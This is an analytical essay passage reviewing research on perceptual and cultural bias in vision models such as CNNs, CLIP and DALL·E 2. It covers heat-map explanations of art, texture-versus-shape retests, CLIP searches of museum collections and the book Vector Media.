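By these standards, the fence study is strong in examining the network's internals instead of just prompting it, but weak in relying on chosen examples and a single Google search. Testing many photographs and classes would help, as would repeating the visualization from different starting noise. Repeating a test on the same photograph would add nothing, because a trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time.

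### Running the program again

In *Metabilder als Forschungswerkzeuge* ("Metapictures as Research Tools"), Hoggenmüller and Klinke (2025) use Mitchell's term "metapicture" for a different kind of image, in which software arranges thousands of small pictures on a surface so that researchers can look for patterns. In one example, the software sorted 40,000 webcam pictures taken in Asia on a single day into a circle by hue and brightness. Repeated pictures formed a bright yellow line from the centre to the edge. When the researchers zoomed in, they found copies of the same maintenance notice in Chinese.

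In another example, Offert and Bell described 1,000 objects from the Museum of Modern Art in New York by eleven numbers each from the catalogue, such as height and date of acquisition. They then arranged the objects with t-SNE, a program that places items with similar numbers close together. Because the program started from random positions, two runs on identical data produced different layouts. Drawings by the architects Louis Kahn and Bernard Tschumi formed groups both times, but in different places.

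The drawings in each group also had similar colours, although the program had no information about colour. Hoggenmüller and Klinke attribute this to the shared context in which the works were made. The museum's cataloguing may also have played a part, because one of the eleven numbers was the museum's object number, so works catalogued together could be grouped together. This supports their main point that such images depend on many choices that researchers rarely report, and so look more objective than they are.

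The same check would work for the fence image. If the figures appeared in repeated runs that started from different noise, they would be better evidence than a single picture, though they could still come from a filter used unchanged in every run. Offert and Bell report no repeated runs.

### Testing explanations on paintings

Schneider (2026) tested explanatory images more systematically in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, comparing seven methods that produce heat maps for CLIP. Given a painting and a word such as "snake", each method highlights the parts of the painting that contributed most to CLIP's score for that word. Four methods trace the score back through the network, and two cover up or isolate parts of the image information and measure how the score changes. The seventh, CLIP Surgery, changes how CLIP processes the image.

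The first experiment used nearly 2,000 images from two collections, IconArt and ArtDL, in which annotators had drawn boxes around saints, angels and other motifs. Schneider drew a box around the largest highlighted area of each heat map and measured its overlap with the annotators' box. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an overlap of one third, which counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.3 and a miss at 0.5. For each method, Schneider used the brightness cut-off that gave the best result.

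| Method | IconArt, 0.3 | IconArt, 0.5 | ArtDL, 0.3 | ArtDL, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8% | 14.8% | 52.3% | 30.2% |
| LeGrad | 27.2% | 13.7% | 43.8% | 25.5% |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1% | 10.4% | 35.6% | 16.7% |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4% | 11.2% | 38.2% | 17.3% |
| LayerCAM | 17.8% | 6.3% | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9% | 3.6% | 26.8% | 7.0% |

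Even the best method missed most objects at the stricter threshold. Object size made a large difference. On ArtDL, at the lower threshold, CLIP Surgery found 75 per cent of large objects and 21 per cent of small ones. LeGrad ran on a different version of CLIP from the other methods, so its scores do not reflect the method alone.

In the second experiment, 33 people recruited through two German universities looked at seven artworks, with two target words for each. They marked the region they thought matched the word, then ranked the seven heat maps by how well they fitted. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest. Schneider measured agreement between participants with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake, but low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres.

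Participants' level of art-historical knowledge had no statistically significant effect on the rankings. This is only weak evidence against the value of expertise, because more than 60 per cent had basic knowledge and only about five people called themselves advanced or expert. The task also involved ranking maps rather than discovering anything. Participants' markings suggest that knowledge does matter. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked Mary Magdalene and another mourner as the Virgin Mary, and identifying the correct figure requires knowing the iconography.

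Schneider asks whether such methods reveal a model's conceptual structure or "merely aestheticize its opacity", and answers that it depends. For the word "thief", the maps of a crucifixion by Antonello da Messina were inconsistent, and one highlighted only the feet of one of the two thieves. Schneider takes this as a sign that CLIP has no stable visual concept of a thief, though the methods could also have failed. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because both experiments measure how well a map agrees with people. If CLIP recognized the Virgin Mary by the arrangement of the figures around her, a map that faithfully showed this would get a low score.

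## Whether the claim holds for newer models

Offert and Bell's best-measured example of perceptual bias is texture bias, the tendency of CNNs to classify objects by surface pattern, whereas people classify them by shape. They took the example from other researchers, whose best-known experiment dates from 2019. A 2025 retest considerably changed the evidence for texture bias.

### Texture, shape and training

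In the 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and others made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to produce, for example, a boat with the texture of a chair. They then asked people and CNNs trained on ImageNet to name the object. The networks tended to choose the class that matched the texture, while people tended to choose the one that matched the shape.

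Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this design:

- The "texture" of a chair also included its colours and recognizable pieces of chair, so a network that answered "chair" may have responded to those pieces.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, background included. A CNN adds up evidence from every position, so the texture had an unfair advantage.
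- People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

They add that a conflict between two cues shows only which one the network follows. The network might still depend heavily on the other cue in ordinary photographs, where the two agree.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. To remove overall shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of category names without icons.

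The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model kept. For example, a standard ResNet50 classified 95.4 per cent of the intact pictures correctly and about 26 per cent of those cut into 36 pieces, so it kept 27.6 per cent of its accuracy. The last two models are vision transformers, which compare patches of a picture with one another instead of sliding filters across it. The others are CNNs.

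| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
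| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was removed than when texture was, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias. But the two treatments were not equally strong by the researchers' own measures. Smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half the texture in a picture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people and networks under the same treatment is safer. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2 per cent and the standard ResNet50's by about 20 per cent, so that network depended on texture more than people did. In a further experiment, the researchers removed two cues at once and found that networks did best when only shape remained, which supports their view that shape matters more to CNNs than the 2019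 result suggested.

The two ResNet50 rows are the strongest evidence against the idea that all common CNNs have the bias. Both use the same architecture, but newer training more than doubled the accuracy that remained without local shape. Architecture may still play a part, because EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did badly even though their developers also used modern training methods. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since certain training methods cover or rearrange parts of pictures, much as the shuffle does. The researchers also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet50 classified them most confidently, so the results provide little evidence about difficult pictures.

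Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet50 from scratch on other kinds of images. It relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs, and more on colour when trained on medical images. Offert and Bell had treated the preference for texture as part of a network's perceptual topology, which they distinguished from skew in the data. In these experiments, the preferred cue changed with the training data even though the architecture stayed the same.

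Training methods make it even harder to separate inductive bias from bias in the dataset. Burgert and colleagues cite work in which measures such as blurring the training pictures increased networks' reliance on shape more than changes of architecture did. Blurring builds in a prior assumption that fine detail is unimportant, so it fits Offert and Bell's definition of an inductive bias. But it also changes the pictures the network learns from, so it could equally count as a change to the dataset.

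### Between a duck and a rabbit

A second way to measure the gap between people and networks is to find out where each draws the line between two categories. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, did this with pictures inspired by the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They took CLIP's embeddings of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit", mixed them, and had the image generator Stable Diffusion make pictures from the mixture:

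mixture = (1 − α) · duck + α · rabbit

At α = 0 the generator produces a duck, at α = 1 a rabbit, and in between a hybrid. Hu and colleagues made 300 pictures with α between 0.3 and 0.7. People had to choose "duck" or "rabbit" for each. For eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, the researchers converted the scores for the relevant categories into a probability of "rabbit". They then fitted the same curve to both sets of answers:

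P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(α − m)])

Here m is the mixture at which the two answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply answers change around that point. If m is 0.4, for instance, a picture made from 40 per cent rabbit is equally likely to get either answer.

The classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people, whose m was closer to 0.5. In a second test with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the midpoint, but the differences were smaller. Most classifiers also switched more sharply than people did.

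This fits Offert and Bell's definition more closely than the texture test does. If someone expects a classifier to separate ducks from rabbits where a person would, the size of the error is the difference between two values of m. But 0.5 is only the midpoint of CLIP's scale, and there is no reason to treat it as the correct boundary.

CNNs, transformers and a network modelled on the brain all gave similar results, so the design of a particular network probably does not explain the shift. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from peculiarities of the generated pictures. If the cause is the shared ImageNet data, they measured a dataset bias that looks like a difference in perception.

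### Searching a museum through CLIP

In Burgert's table, CLIP is within three and a half percentage points of people in every column, and within one point on local shape, where the standard ResNet50 did worst. On this measure, the gap that Offert and Bell described in 2020 has almost closed for CLIP, the model Offert studied next. His later work accordingly deals less with textures and edges than with the cultural associations a model makes between pictures and words.

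CLIP's shared space makes it possible to search unlabelled pictures with a phrase. The program compares the embedding of the phrase, u, with that of each picture, v, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| · |v|)

Here |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Offert and Bell built imgs.ai, a search engine that ranks pictures from museum collections this way.

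In his 2023 essay on history, Offert used CLIP to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "Las Meninas", a painting the museum does not own. The results included photographs by Joel Meyerowitz and Robert Doisneau that, like the painting, play with who is looking at whom. A search for "images of the Holocaust" returned US Army photographs historically connected to the Holocaust, but also unrelated pictures, such as ones of volcanic lava and several pairs of shoes. Offert infers that CLIP has absorbed the visual language in which people remember the Holocaust, including its metaphors.

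The inference is plausible but weak, because this kind of search always returns the closest matches, even when none are close, and Offert picked out the ones that made sense to him. He could have tested it by mixing the results with random photographs from the same museum and asking viewers who didn't know which were which to pick the ones that evoked the Holocaust. All the results were black and white, which Offert takes as a sign of CLIP's limits. He does not report what share of the museum's photographs are black and white, so readers cannot tell how unusual this is.

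### The past as old photographs

Offert tested this suspicion on DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022 and that uses CLIP's embeddings. One image, of a fascist parade in 1935, looked like an early Kodachrome slide, with red flags against subdued sepia tones. He had asked for a colour photograph but not for old film. In further trials with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, he needed many extra keywords to remove the historical look.

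Offert describes the pattern with the terms "semantic" and "syntactic", which he and Bell had used in 2020. These models easily produce semantic novelty, such as an astronaut on a horse. Syntactic novelty, meaning a familiar subject in an unfamiliar kind of picture, is harder for them. DALL·E 2 could draw a cartoon of a cat driving a car, but a realistic colour photograph of the same scene took a lot of work. Offert fears that fascism will seem unable to return because it is shown only in old photographs.

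Offert calls the model's contribution "surplus remediation". Remediation means presenting one medium through another, as when a website shows a scanned photograph. Everything we see of 1935 has passed through some medium, and the surplus is whatever the model adds. If 90 per cent of the training pictures of the 1930s looked old-fashioned and 99 per cent of the generated ones did, the surplus would be nine percentage points.

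Offert gives no such figures. He concedes that the default is not very surprising, since people also know the period from its photographs. A real colour photograph from 1935 would also have an early-colour look, so DALL·E 2 may have followed the date in the request. The difficulty of removing the look is better evidence, but Offert does not say how many trials he ran.

Requests for particular historical images failed in the opposite way. When prompted for the ancient sculpture of Laocoön and his sons being attacked by serpents, DALL·E 2 produced a serene Black family. For "Tank Man, 1989", it produced a soldier looking proudly at a tank instead of a protester blocking one. Offert attributes the family's skin colour to a change OpenAI had made that summer to the software around the model, so the picture reflected that software as well as the model.

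*A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) examines that change. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. The same day, the user Andy Baio requested pictures of signs without specifying what they should spell, and some showed people holding signs that read "woman" or "black". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to users' prompts. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI openly had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts.

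Offert and Phan argue that critics should now concentrate on the model, partly because datasets have become too large to inspect. LAION-5B, a public dataset, contains 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts, and critics have searched LAION data with a tool that runs on CLIP. This is a good argument that nobody can read such a dataset without relying on a model. However, Offert and Phan wrongly describe LAION as CLIP's training data. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own unpublished collection, and LAION's makers later used CLIP to select their pairs.

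The repair does not show whether the fault lay in the data or the model, since adding words to a prompt changes neither. Offert and Phan themselves say that DALL·E 2 reproduced the whiteness of Western visual culture all too accurately, which suggests that the fault lay in the training pictures at least as much as in the model.

### Which parts of Paris look like Paris

Leonardo Impett, a digital humanities scholar at Cambridge, and Offert ran a more systematic test in *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023). They collected 10,000 Google Street View images of Paris at regular intervals of latitude and longitude, and used CLIP to score each one against the phrase "a photo of Paris". Every image was literally a photo of Paris, but the scores were high in the centre, especially around landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and low towards the edge of the city. The Paris locations that scored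 highest for Los Angeles were on the periphery.

The regular grid improves on the fence study because Impett and Offert did not choose places based on the results they would produce. It shows that CLIP associates "Paris" with monuments and nineteenth-century boulevards. That would mislead a planner who used CLIP to study the whole city, but it might not surprise a tourist, who would probably pick out the same streets. Here too, the size of the perceptual bias depends on the user. Impett and Offert did not ask Parisians or visitors to score the images, so there is no human map to compare with CLIP's.

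### Separating the model from its data

A skew in the training pictures could produce every pattern that Offert and his co-authors found in these studies. People who write "Paris" under a photograph online have often photographed a landmark, and most surviving photographs of 1935 look old. To show that the model contributes something of its own, a researcher would have to keep the data fixed and change the model, which outsiders cannot do with CLIP and DALL·E 2. Offert acknowledges in his 2023 essay that CLIP's training data are largely unknown.

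Comparing several models helps only a little. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) compared three CLIP-type models on 301 artworks: OpenAI's CLIP, the open version OpenCLIP, and Google's SigLIP. For each pair of contrasting phrases, Boisnard subtracted one phrase's embedding from the other's to get a direction, then measured how far each artwork lay along it. SigLIP placed 59.4 per cent of the works on the "politically engaged" side, and OpenCLIP placed 4 per cent there. Between "building, landscape" and "human body, face", CLIP placed 59.7 per cent of the works on the human side, OpenCLIP 52.1 per cent and SigLIP 6.9 per cent.

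CLIP and OpenCLIP have the same architecture but different training data, and they gave similar results for the human body. SigLIP differs from both in its data and training method, and its result was very different. This may reflect its design, but Google's undisclosed data could also explain it. The percentages are also sensitive to the zero point. Even the nudes that SigLIP placed furthest towards "body" scored only about 0.03, so a slight shift of the zero point could move many works from one side to the other.

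Impett and Offert reply, in effect, that the separation is the wrong goal. They hold that nobody can study pictures with such a model without also studying the model, and that scholars must interpret a collection and the training data in light of each other. This is sound advice for someone using CLIP as a research tool, since an art historian who gets only black-and-white results should be suspicious whatever the cause.

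The reply does not help anyone who wants to repair the fault, because new pictures will not fix a problem with the design. Impett and Offert also keep the distinction themselves, in a footnote that lists dataset bias and inductive bias separately and cites Offert's essay on history as a source on inductive bias. The essay cannot support that, for the reason just given. Because OpenCLIP's training data come from LAION's public collection, researchers could train two different designs on the same image-text pairs and repeat the Paris experiment with both.

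### Vector Media

Impett and Offert develop the argument in their book *Vector Media*, which the University of Minnesota Press published on 28 April 2026 (University of Cambridge, 2026). In a talk based on the book, Impett and Offert (2025) locate the bias of large visual models in "the logic of representation itself" as well as in what the models represent. By this logic they mean embedding, which they trace from nineteenth-century vector mathematics through computational biology in the 1980s to current models that handle text, images and sound together.

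Their central concept is neural exchange value, the value a cultural object acquires by becoming a vector that a program can compare with others. They base it on Karl Marx's account of how a coat can be worth twenty yards of linen. Coats and linen have different uses, but a price makes them comparable regardless of use. An embedding likewise makes a photograph of a cathedral comparable with a sentence or a recording by omitting the differences between looking, reading and listening.

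Impett and Offert found a precedent in the 1977 doctoral thesis on computer vision by Geoffrey Hinton, later a pioneer of deep learning. Berry (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*. Hinton's program had to choose between competing hypotheses about a scene. He cited Marx's argument that goods must share some property to have prices, and proposed probability as the property that hypotheses share. Berry concludes that the logic of exchange was "already built into the design" of today's systems. One passage is not enough to support this conclusion. Hinton was comparing hypotheses by their probability, and a position in an embedding space is not a probability. The passage shows that the analogy occurred to an important researcher, but later engineers could have arrived at embeddings without it.

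The book keeps the main idea of the 2020 paper, that better data would not remove every bias, and presents the study of embedding spaces as a complement to the study of datasets. It also keeps the link with image studies. A 2025 conference that Impett organized around this work was titled *Machine Bildwissenschaft*.

The claim now concerns a different kind of bias, however. In 2020 the bias was a gap between one system and someone's expectations, so its size could vary and a new training method could reduce it. In a later talk about the book *Vector Media*, Offert (2026) calls the bias "inevitable". Burgert's retest does not count against this claim, because a ResNet50 that relies less on texture still turns pictures into vectors. But the claim is also harder to test, because every embedding model would have the bias, leaving none for comparison.

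The media theorist David M. Berry wrote an early response that is sympathetic but not independent. In *The Vector Medium*, Berry (2026) thanks the authors for a pre-publication copy and Impett for comments on the essay. His example of what embedding may lose is "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom", which conflict but would lie close together because they share a topic. He gives no measurements, and the conflict need not be lost, because two close vectors can still differ in a way that a program can detect.

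Berry also accepts Impett and Offert's observation that different models have incompatible embedding spaces, so the same concept has different coordinates in each. But he argues that vectors still form a single medium, just as JPEG and PNG are formats within a single digital medium. The comparison is imperfect, since a program can convert a JPEG into a PNG by way of the pixels, whereas Berry says that nobody can recover the original from an embedding. The incompatibility also limits what the book's thesis can explain. SigLIP and CLIP both turn artworks into vectors, so this shared operation cannot explain why one placed 7 per cent of Boisnard's artworks on the human side and the other 60 per cent.
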